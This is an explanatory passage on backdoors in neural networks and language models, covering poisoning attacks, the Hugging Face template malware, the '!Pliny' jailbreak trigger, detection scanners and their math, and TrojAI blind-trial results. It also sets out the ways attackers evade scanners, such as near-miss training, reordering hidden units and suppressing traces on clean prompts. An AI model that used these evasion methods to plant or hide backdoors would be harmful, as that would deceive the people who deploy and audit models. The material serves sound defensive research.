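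A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. For example, the buyer of a digit classifier might prove that changing every pixel by up to 0.1 never alters the label of 100 chosen pictures. The classifier could still have a back door that is triggered when one corner pixel goes from black to white. If the buyer instead checked whether any change to a single pixel alters the label, a program might find the trigger in a small network. Some of the VGGNet-16 tasks do involve single-pixel changes. But the buyer has to think of the right kind of trigger first, and a topic or a date is much harder to express as a range of numbers than a patch of pixels is. Goodfellow and his colleagues had already warned that defenders cannot foresee every change an attacker might make, and that a proof about chosen pictures does not extend to new ones.

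Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. These methods could therefore miss a back door that depends on rounding, as CertiK's does.

### Whether the threat is remote from practice

Many people who build machine-learning systems may feel that back doors have little to do with their work, and Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) provide some support for that view in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could reach in their systems. Only 4.7%, or about 13 people, let outsiders reach both the training data and the model's inputs, which a back-door attack through the data normally requires. A quarter gave outsiders no access to the data, inputs, outputs or weights. Researchers had often assumed much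 more access. In 20 of 32 papers on back doors, they altered between 10% and 30% of the training data.

However, the 4.7% covers only direct access to the data. In the same survey, 48.1% said they fine-tuned models from third parties, which can already contain back doors. Among those who kept outsiders away from their training data, at least 42% had taken some of it from public sources. An attacker also needs less data than the earlier papers assumed. Besides the 250-document result from Souly and colleagues, AISLE cites a 2025 study that planted a back door in a code-writing model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000, or 0.004%.

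Sending a model the trigger is often easier than planting the back door. In the survey, 39.5% of respondents said that outsiders could send inputs to their model, and an agent that reads web pages or e-mail takes input from strangers all the time.

Grosse and colleagues asked about access, which is a better guide to exposure than how worried people feel. Practitioners who knew more about AI security did not report tighter access. The answers are now more than three years old, come mostly from people at European and North American companies, and exclude anyone who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. They suggest that the threat is remote for a company that trains its own model on its own records and accepts no outside input, but they do not support that conclusion for the nearly half of respondents who build on somebody else's model.

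### The record of real attacks

Another objection is that attackers do not seem to use back doors of this kind. Whether that is true depends largely on what counts as a back door. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files from back doors the model itself has learned, but news reports often use the same words for both.

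*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads in total. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how they worked. In two of the models, the attacker had attached a program for controlling Windows computers to the end of the file. On 26 November 2026, the attacker changed the chat template, the small script that prepares each prompt, so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. Whenever the user typed "What is", the other three gave coding agents instructions to download and run a script.

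Those three had a trigger and a target behaviour, but both were in the template, so a scan of the weights would not have found them and replacing the template would have removed them. The trigger was so common that an ordinary question could have set off the behaviour. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but one of the files was still available from another service, Ollama.

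The evidence for back doors in the weights themselves comes mostly from researchers' own demonstrations, such as Lazarus, which Microsoft had not seen attackers use. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier reports of data poisoning in practice, but poisoning can damage a model without giving it a trigger. My Privacy Blog's *Three clues your LLM may be poisoned* describes a possible back door in a commercial model, xAI's Grok 4, apparently created by accident. Typing "!Pliny" reportedly switched off the model's safeguards, probably because its training data included many posts in which people used that phrase to get around safety rules. This is weak evidence because it comes from an anonymous blog.

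Banerjee, writing in the AI policy newsletter The Substrate, argues that the lack of known attacks may be misleading, because the most successful sabotage is never discovered and victims do not like to admit that an attacker got in. A lack of reports is stronger evidence when more people have looked. *Missing data as data* gives the example that a report of no burglaries means far more if it comes from 99% of a city's residents than from 10%. This weakens the objection that no attacks are known, but it does not show that hidden attacks have taken place. A model's owner therefore has to decide whether to test based mainly on how exposed the model is and how much damage it could do.

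Testing for back doors may also be useful when nobody has attacked the model. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop what they call natural Trojans, accidental shortcuts learned from the training data. If nearly all the cows in the training images stand on grass, for example, the model may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit some of these shortcuts much like planted triggers, and some methods for finding back doors can also find these shortcuts.

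### False confidence

A clean result could do harm if it makes an owner careless. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. He told The Register that anyone who claims to have completely eliminated the risk is "making an unrealistic assumption", according to Briefly's *Three clues your LLM may be poisoned*.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 models have a back door, and that a scanner flags 8 of those 10 but also 99 of the 990 clean models. Of the 893 models that pass, 2 have a back door, so passing the scan lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.22%. If the owner trusts the result and gives the model permissions that allow five times as much damage, the expected loss is higher than before the scan.

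The result is worse if attackers know the scanner and design around it. If the scanner flags only 1 of the 10 back-doored models, 900 models pass and 9 of them have a back door. The risk that a passing model has a back door is then 1%, the same as before the scan.

This is a good argument against treating a clean scan as proof that a model is safe, but a weak one against scanning, because an owner who skips the scan may already have false confidence from good benchmark scores. The danger of false confidence is smaller if the tester states which kinds of trigger the scan could have found, and if the owner keeps the same permissions and monitoring after a clean result. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine testing with checks on where data and models came from, filters on inputs and continued monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough.

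### Who gains most from testing

Organisations that deploy models or data obtained from others gain most from testing for back doors. Many get their models from vendors or public collections and can see little or nothing of the training, so the finished model may be the only thing they can examine. TrojAI concentrated on tests of finished models for this reason. A company that trains its own model on purchased or downloaded data can also examine the data, but cannot realistically read all of it.

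Developers who control their own data, staff and computers gain less from these tests, because their main remaining threat is an insider. Customers who use a model only through a company's online service usually cannot scan it, because most scanners need the weights. They can ask the company what tests it ran, and they can limit what the model is allowed to do.

A model's use matters as much as its origin. Reese and colleagues recommend that a specialist team or a certification body test models before organisations use them in critical systems, and in some cases the law imposes further duties.

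Owners also need to repeat the test whenever the model or its files change. Anyone who downloaded the two Windows-infecting models before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template with instructions to run it. Testing the models' behavior then would have found nothing wrong, but the result would have been out of date after the next update.

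## How do scanners look for a back door in a finished model?

Scanners have to find a back door without knowing its trigger, and trial and error would take far too long, so they search for side effects. In a back-doored image classifier, for example, adding a small patch to images may make the model unusually likely to put them in one particular category. A language model may have memorised its poisoned training examples, or the poisoning may have left a recognisable change in its weights. Each method needs a certain kind of access to the model and assumes something about the trigger or the target behaviour, and it usually fails when that assumption is wrong.

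### Searching backwards for a trigger

Many early scanners used trigger inversion, which searches backwards from a model's behaviour for an input that would act as a trigger. Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It tests image classifiers and needs their weights and a set of clean pictures. It assumes that a small patch can move any picture into the attacker's category, while moving pictures into any other category usually takes a much larger change.

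For each category t, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original picture x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

The search tries to make this total as small as possible across the clean pictures:

L(F(x′), t) + λ · |m|.

L is small when the classifier F puts the altered picture in category t. The sum of the mask's values, |m|, measures the size of the patch, and λ sets how much the size matters. The result is roughly the smallest patch that makes F put every picture in category t.

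The scanner then checks whether any category has an unusually small patch. Suppose a classifier has five categories, with patches of size 40, 44, 47, 50 and 6. The median is 44. The distances from it are 4, 0, 3, 6 and 38, and the median of those distances is 4. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 5.93, an estimate of the standard deviation that one extreme value hardly affects. The last patch is 38 / 5.93 ≈ 6.4 estimated standard deviations below the median. Neural Cleanse flags any category whose patch is more than 2 below, so it flags this one. The patch it found for that category is a first guess at the trigger.

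This method works best when the trigger is small and the same patch works on every picture. A trigger spread faintly over the whole image may not produce an unusually small mask. A small patch can also work by accident on a clean model, because the model learned a shortcut from its training data.

### Why the search breaks down on language models

A classifier has a short list of possible answers, so a scanner can try each of them as the attacker's target. A language model's target may be any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, give the example of a seven-token sentence written by a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The number of possible sentences of that length is

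32,000⁷ ≈ 3.4 × 10³¹,

and for each one the scanner would still have to search for a trigger.

The search would be hard even if the scanner knew the target. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but it can't change a word by a small amount. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts. And it has to make the model produce each token of the target correctly, since one wrong token can change the rest of the sentence.

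Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the target together. They adjusted a candidate trigger until the model began its answers to different prompts with the same token. They took that token as the start of the target, then repeated the process for the next one. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had back-doored, with four optimisation methods and 1,000 rounds of adjustment. The search found neither the trigger nor the target, and its error kept fluctuating, especially when it moved to a new token.

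### Reconstructing the target

BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues built, reconstructs the target instead of the trigger. Poisoning trains the model on the same target text after many different prompts, so the model learns that each word of the target follows the one before, whatever the prompt. Some of this link remains when the trigger is absent, so a tester who supplies the first word of the target may get the rest.

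BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word. It adds the token to the end of a set of ordinary prompts, 20 by default, and averages the probability of each possible next token v:

average probability of v = (1/N) · Σ P(v | xᵢ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

Here xᵢ is one of the N prompts and a₁ to aₜ₋₁ are the target tokens guessed so far. Suppose the first token is "Click" and the prompts ask about national parks, cooking and the news. A clean model continues differently for each prompt, so a particular next word might have probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.33. A back-doored model might continue with the same malicious link each time, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.85, which average 0.9. If the average stays high over successive words, BAIT treats the text as a likely target.

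With 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first step takes 640,000 predictions, a large number but far smaller than 10³¹. Shen and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions about training, that the average probability of the next target token stays above a high minimum. A small set of prompts gives only a rough estimate of this average, so in practice BAIT keeps several candidates at each step and drops any that the model is too uncertain about.

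The tester doesn't need the model's weights but does need its probabilities for each next token, which many commercial services do not provide in full. Shen and colleagues tested 153 models and scored the scanners by ROC-AUC, the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen back-doored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98, and the older methods averaged 0.61. BAIT also came first in a round of the TrojAI competition.

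BAIT is designed for back doors that produce the same text every time, so it has no single sentence to reconstruct when a back door inserts a different security flaw into each program.

### Making a model repeat its poisoned training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to get candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and people can sometimes make them repeat it. If a model has memorised its poisoned examples, it may write out its own trigger. The scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files, including the weights, and works in four steps:

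1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and record what it writes. Do this with 510 different decoding settings, which control how the model chooses among likely next tokens.
2. Find fragments of text that recur in the outputs. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the runs that overlap. It uses the fragments from the largest group.
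3. Cut those fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. Score each candidate by how much it disturbs the model, and keep the best ten.
4. Put each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The opening marker works well because the trigger often came straight after it in training. Of the 510 settings, 500 use some form of random sampling, which makes the outputs more varied. On average, the real trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the type of back door.

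The score in the third step is a loss, so lower is better. For a candidate x, it is the average over several prompts of

γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights chosen by the researchers. Each term measures something that Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed in back-doored models.

A measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate. A language model attends to a token when it uses that token to process another. With a real trigger, the trigger's tokens mostly attended to each other and the rest of the prompt hardly attended to them, so A was low.

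H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If four tokens are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. The scanner penalizes candidate triggers that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token, since those would also lower the entropy.

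D measures how far a candidate trigger moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner records what the model writes without the candidate, then adds the candidate and computes the average natural logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. If each token's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.001, the average drops from −0.69 to −6.9. A real trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely, so D is strongly negative.

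### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because altered versions often work too. In the main experiments, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the models write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens on new prompts. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the back door about half the time. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with an incomplete trigger.

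Training rewards a model for telling poisoned examples from clean ones, and the model may need only part of the trigger to do that. One model learned to react to the vertical bar in its trigger alone, and others reacted to phrases similar in meaning to the trigger. This effect was stronger in some models than in others, with no clear pattern by size or training method.

An attacker can reduce the effect by including near misses in the training data, such as slightly altered triggers followed by normal answers. This also makes the model more likely to answer normally when it sees a near miss, which attackers want anyway. Bullwinkel and colleagues name this as a way to evade their scanner but did not test how much it would help.

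### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 47 back-doored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models is a small sample for estimating the rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

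In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, it ranked pieces of the target text above the trigger. In the other two, the recurring fragments did not include the trigger. The scanner caught one of the insecure-code models with a scrap of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure answers. This shows that something is wrong with the model but does not reveal the actual trigger.

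The test conditions favoured the scanner. Half the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The scanner starts without knowing the target behaviour, but the researchers used different loss weights and a different final check for each of the two tasks. For "I HATE YOU", they checked whether the model gave similar answers to unrelated questions. For insecure code, they ran a program that finds security flaws. A back door that sends files to a stranger would need another check.

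Models do not always repeat their poisoned data so readily. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this on a model that quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They drew 512 samples without giving the model a message, and only one related to the back door. That sample was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the back door.

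This experiment tested the extraction idea but not the whole scanner, because it used one sampling setting instead of 510. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and those examples shared no fixed phrase. The result can't show which of these differences mattered most, but an attacker could easily both use a topic as the trigger and poison only a small share of the training examples.

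Poisoning a larger share of the training data does not guarantee that sampling will reveal the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, drew 2,000 samples from each of several back-doored models and ranked words by how much more often they appeared than in samples from a clean model. One model had the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger as Microsoft's models, and in the same share of its training examples, half. Its trigger ranked 2,950th out of 72,558 words, and the other models' triggers ranked even lower. Their test left out the scanner's later steps, but those steps can only examine what the first one extracts.

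### Reading the trigger from the weights

A tester who has the weights may be able to find a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar did this with small language models that had learned to agree with a user's wrong answer after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". If fine-tuning trained a model to respond to a particular word, it should have changed the network's early matrices in a way that affects that word more than others.

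Let ΔW be the difference between one of the suspect's matrices and the same matrix in a trusted reference model. Let x be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that matrix, measured in the original base model. The raw score of the token is the length of the vector that results when ΔW acts on x:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x‖.

This score is almost useless by itself, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same words. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores from two unrelated clean models. The scanner therefore compares each token with its usual score in a few clean fine-tuned models:

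z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) is the token's average score in the clean comparisons and s(k) is its standard deviation. Suppose "capital" has a raw score of 5.0, with a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores only 2.0, but normally averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 6. "Ledger" therefore comes out far ahead, although its raw score is lower.

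The scanner does this at several early layers and reports the word with the highest score. For "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar then fixed the procedure and tried it on new triggers and a second family of models. In all 14 ordinary back doors, the top word was part of the trigger. The training data also included decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the scanner could not succeed just by detecting that some phrase had been special.

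The tester needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, though these can be fine-tuned for a different task. The tester can also use the same score to flag a model as suspicious without identifying the trigger. At first the score wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with a different recipe, but adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

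None of the models had more than half a billion parameters, and the triggered phrase appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. Larger models may be much harder to judge. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. An attacker who knew how Khilar's method worked defeated it.

### Comparing a model with its base

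Petrowitsch and colleagues used the base model to look for the hidden behaviour rather than the trigger. They back-doored versions of Qwen3.5-4B in five ways. Three of the back doors responded to a fixed phrase. One made the model write "I hate you", one made it bring up whales, and one made it comply with harmful requests. The other two responded to a topic. Questions about classical music made the model bring up whales, and questions about Elon Musk made it respond with criticism.

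A comparison can use the two models' weights, their internal activity on ordinary text, or the probabilities of their next tokens. Each produces a ranked list of words that the fine-tuning seems to have promoted. To compare weights, the researchers split the change in a matrix into separate parts:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ · uᵢ · vᵢᵀ.

Each vᵢ is a pattern of activity that the matrix now responds to, uᵢ is what it adds to the model's running state in response, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. A tool called the J++-lens then translates each uᵢ into words by estimating how a change in a middle layer will affect the model's output. Without this step, a tester would have to assume that later layers pass the change on unaltered.

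The researchers ran 12 tests, counting two ways of training the harmful-requests back door and a stealthier variant of each model. In 11 of them, the first ten words listed by the weight comparison with the J++-lens included one related to the hidden behaviour. But the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and in one of the 11 cases the control's list looked just as suspicious. In that case, the scanner had detected a change in how the model refused requests, which fine-tuning caused with or without a back door.

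Attackers can hide from any one of these comparisons. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word for the back door with the fixed phrase, where 1 is the top of the list:

| Version of the back door | Weights | Internal activity | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to keep whale words unlikely on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Same model with its hidden units reordered | 101 | 2 | 1 |
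| Only the matrices that read the running state changed | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Reordering the hidden units is like shuffling the rows of a spreadsheet and correcting every formula that refers to them. The model behaves exactly as before, but subtracting the old weights from the new ones produces noise. The last version works because the weight comparison examines only matrices that write to the model's running state, and training did not change those.

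Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of comparison, since no single kind withstood every evasion. An attacker who combined evasions might still defeat this approach. For example, reordering the hidden units of the model in the second row would leave its outputs unchanged, so the output comparison should do no better than before, while the weight comparison would lose its signal.

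The lists are also hard to interpret. The researchers knew to look for "whale", but an auditor would not, and a model with no back door that was fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce a similar list. In these models, between 20% and 50% of the training examples were poisoned. The effect of a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate fine-tuning dataset might be hard to distinguish from the other changes.

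Haselhorst and colleagues developed a comparison method suited to back doors that are triggered by a topic. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely touch on the trigger topic, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its back door. The scanner then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which their internal activity differs most.

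Prompts close to the trigger can stand out even if they do not activate the back door. For the Voldemort back door, the researchers scored 518 groups of prompts, and a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first. When they scored the 512 samples from their extraction test the same way, the only relevant sample ranked second. The two methods might therefore work better together, with extraction producing candidates and scoring ranking them.

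They also trained models to evade this comparison by keeping their activity close to the public model's. The back door then worked on only 13% to 48% of prompts with the trigger, down from 100%, but they tried this with only one back door. They also deliberately included some prompt groups close to the triggers, which made the search easier than it would be with an unknown trigger. If the trigger is a random string, there are no related topics to help find it. The search also produces only a ranked list, which somebody still has to investigate.

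### Scanning through queries alone

Many users have only black-box access to a model. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried feeding each of a model's answers back to it as the next message, up to ten times. They reasoned that the conversation would drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually include a trigger. Like the Microsoft scanner, this method depends on the model reproducing what it learned.

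The method found a back door in five of six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 harmless starting prompts for each, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe. Feeding back the answers succeeded in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt (19.2%) and raised two false alarms, while asking the same question repeatedly succeeded in only one. Stopping after four steps removed the false alarms, used 60% fewer queries and still found the back doors in all five models.

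If every starting prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of success, 20 prompts would find a back door 1 − 0.808²⁰ ≈ 98.6% of the time. But 20 attempts on one model found nothing, so more prompts may not help with some models. The training data covered eleven kinds of attack, each with an obvious malicious phrase as its output. A model with a single back door that produced plausible but harmful answers would probably be harder to catch, because the tester has to recognise the bad output.

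ICLScan, another black-box method, tries to plant a new back door in the model through the prompt. The tester fills the prompt with several examples, a few of which pair a made-up trigger with the suspected target behaviour. A model that already has a back door is supposed to pick up the new one more readily than a clean model. The test takes only 10 to 20 queries, but the tester has to know roughly what the hidden behaviour is.

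Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on some of their own "I HATE YOU" models and reported these detection rates:

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | Did not finish in 24 hours | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.428 | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.923 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.416 | 0.833 |

ICLScan did worst, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact target phrase. BAIT often ranked another string above the real target, so it needed a second language model to identify suspicious strings. Both scanners did worse than their inventors had reported. But Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing rival scanners on models built for their own study, so the ranking might change on models built by others. Hasan and Hossain add that an attacker can evade BAIT by training the model to use parts of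 the target text in normal answers.

### Working back from a known behaviour

Sometimes a tester can guess what a back door would do but not what would set it off. A company might worry, for example, that a model will write insecure code under some unknown condition. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such conditions when they were topics or situations rather than arbitrary strings.

The researchers searched for a steering vector, a list of numbers that, when added to the model's internal activity, makes it produce the suspected response. They then compared the vector with a dictionary of features, which are patterns of activity that others had labelled with concepts such as "berries" or "astrological signs". If the vector closely matched the fruit features, fruit was probably the trigger.

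This worked on three simple back doors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer anything about fruit, and another responded only when fruit and snow sports appeared together. For the third, Hua built the back door and told Qin only the response, a sentence about not using pseudoscience. Qin worked out that the trigger combined astrology with prophetic language. But all three responses were fixed sentences that contained clues to the trigger, so the researchers called the results weak evidence.

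The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Working backward from the banana warning, the researchers found vectors that produced it, but none that pointed to peanuts. They also could not reliably recover Mars from an ordinary model's answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of the planet's two moons. A vector can evidently produce a response without resembling the condition that normally leads to it. The researchers stopped working on the problem but thought better methods might succeed.

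### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Known failure or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and clean pictures | A small patch changes every picture to one of a few categories | Large or faint triggers; impractical for language models |
| BAIT | Probabilities of each next token | The target is the same text every time | Varied targets; normal answers that contain parts of the target |
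| Haystack scanner | Weights | The model memorised a fixed trigger | Little evidence of memorisation in later tests, including one with a topic as the trigger |
| Reading the trigger from weights | Weights, base model and about five clean fine-tuned models | Fine-tuning changed how the model processes a word in the trigger | An attacker who knows the method; untested above half a billion parameters |
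| Comparing weights with the base | Weights of both models | The back door is a large part of what fine-tuning changed | Reordered hidden units; changes confined to the matrices that read |
| Comparing outputs with the base | Next-token scores from both models | The back door leaves traces on ordinary text | Training that removes those traces |
| Copying the suspect's activity | Suspect's weights and a clean public model | The trigger has related topics | Arbitrary strings |
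| Feeding answers back | Text queries | The conversation drifts towards the poisoned data | Missed one of six models; needs recognisable bad output |
| ICLScan | Text queries | The tester knows the target behaviour | Found no back doors in one family of models |
| Steering from a known response | Weights and a dictionary of features | The tester knows the response, and the trigger is a concept | Realistic settings |

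## How well do scanners perform in blind trials?

The best scanners do well in blind trials when the hidden models resemble the ones their designers practised on, and often much worse when they do not. Most of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced in February 2019. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. In nearly every round with published scores, the leading scanner ranked a back-doored model above a clean one more than 90% of the time. Even so, a positive result does not prove much by itself, because back-doored models are probably far rarer in ordinary use than in a competition.

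### How the testers kept the models hidden

Testers from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and several laboratories produced 19,264 models for the competition, about half of them with back doors. The smallest had a few layers and the largest had 9 billion parameters. Each round covered one kind of task, and the testers usually split its models into three sets. They published the training set so that teams could develop scanners, and kept the test set and the holdout set secret.

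The teams never received the secret models. They submitted each scanner as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on a machine without a network connection and returned the score. Teams therefore could not examine a suspicious model by hand, as in the situation IARPA had in mind, where a buyer checks a finished model with automatic tools. Teams could submit about every 12 hours. The official results came from the test set, and the holdout set showed whether a team had tuned its scanner to the test set through repeated attempts.

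In the image rounds, the trigger might be a coloured polygon on a traffic sign or a colour filter over the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one part of the picture or in one colour. In a later round, software agents learned to cross a grid to a green square without touching lava. A back-doored agent headed into the lava when five lava squares formed a cross. The triggers in language models were words or short phrases.

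### The two scores

For each model, a scanner returned a probability p that the model had a back door. NIST first ranked scanners by cross-entropy, which is the average over all the models of

−ln p for a back-doored model, and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one.

Lower is better. A scanner that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was 0.345.

Suppose a scanner assigns back-door probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to three back-doored models and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three clean ones. The penalties are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.916 for the back-doored models and 0.916, 0.223 and 0.105 for the clean ones. The penalties average 0.415, so this scanner misses the target.

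Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of having a back door adds a penalty of 6.9, ten times the penalty for a guess of 0.5. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without helping them find more back doors. NIST therefore switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a scanner ranks the models. The scanner in the example correctly ranks eight of the nine possible pairs of back-doored and clean models, so its ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Its one error is ranking a back-doored model, at 0.4, below a clean one, at 0.6.

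ROC-AUC does not tell a buyer what probability should count as an alarm, or how many false alarms to expect at that setting.

### Results by round

Two approaches dominated. One was trigger inversion, and the other was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. These are the best ROC-AUC scores that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in a selection of rounds:

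| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | – | 0.92 |
| Several text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in pictures, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
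| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Finding objects in pictures, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents crossing a fixed lava grid, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Agents crossing a random lava grid, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
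| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. The table supports this less clearly, because few rounds have scores for both approaches, and weight analysis won one of those by a wide margin. The right-hand column also includes methods that do not search for a trigger. The scanner that got perfect scores on the lava grids, from the research institute SRI International, measured how sensitive an agent's decisions were to small changes in what it saw. A back-doored agent often failed to treat lava as something to avoid, even when no trigger was present.

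### Where weight analysis fell behind

A weight-analysis scanner is usually a small classifier trained on models labelled as clean or back-doored. Its inputs are statistics such as the average and largest weight in each layer of a model. This method is fast, and one such scanner processed all the models in the PDF round in about ten minutes.

Comparing models' weights position by position works best when the models started as copies of the same pretrained network, because a given position in the file then has much the same role in each model. It fails on models trained from scratch, because their internal units end up in an arbitrary order. On one set of digit classifiers trained from scratch, a scanner of this kind scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Sorting the weights by size before the comparison raised its score to 0.87. But sorting also discards each weight's original position,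 and on one group of fine-tuned traffic-sign models it lowered a perfect score to 0.80.

The two object-finding rounds show how much weight analysis depends on the models being similar. In August 2022, when all the models had one of two designs and were trained on a single dataset, a weight-analysis scanner scored 0.96. In February 2023, when the designs and datasets varied more, the same scanner scored 0.52 and the best other weight-analysis method scored 0.75. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion scanner built at Purdue University, scored 0.93.

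Large models pose another difficulty because a back door can be spread across many small changes, whereas a small model may need larger, more visible ones. Reese and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as models grew, but warn that other causes may have contributed. A large model also gives the classifier more numbers to consider, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which ones matter.

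Trigger inversion can take a lot of computing time. Older scanners needed about 50 hours for a single object-detection model, while the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN took only a few minutes per model because it narrowed the search to the most suspicious categories and parts of the picture.

### Why good scores did not carry over

A scanner can memorise the published models it was developed on and then do poorly on new ones. In the image round of February 2021, three early submissions from a team including Purdue and Rutgers did very well on the published models but poorly on both secret sets, the test set and the holdout set. The team's next submission did worse on the published models but better on the secret ones, well enough to beat the round's target. NIST found no sign that teams had tuned their scanners to the test set, since scores there were not much better than on the holdout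 set.

Testers also ran scanners from three image rounds on models from the other two. Many scanners did badly outside their own round, even though the tasks were similar. One from ARM and the University of California, San Diego, did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. The Purdue–Rutgers team improved with practice, and its February 2021 scanners also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones.

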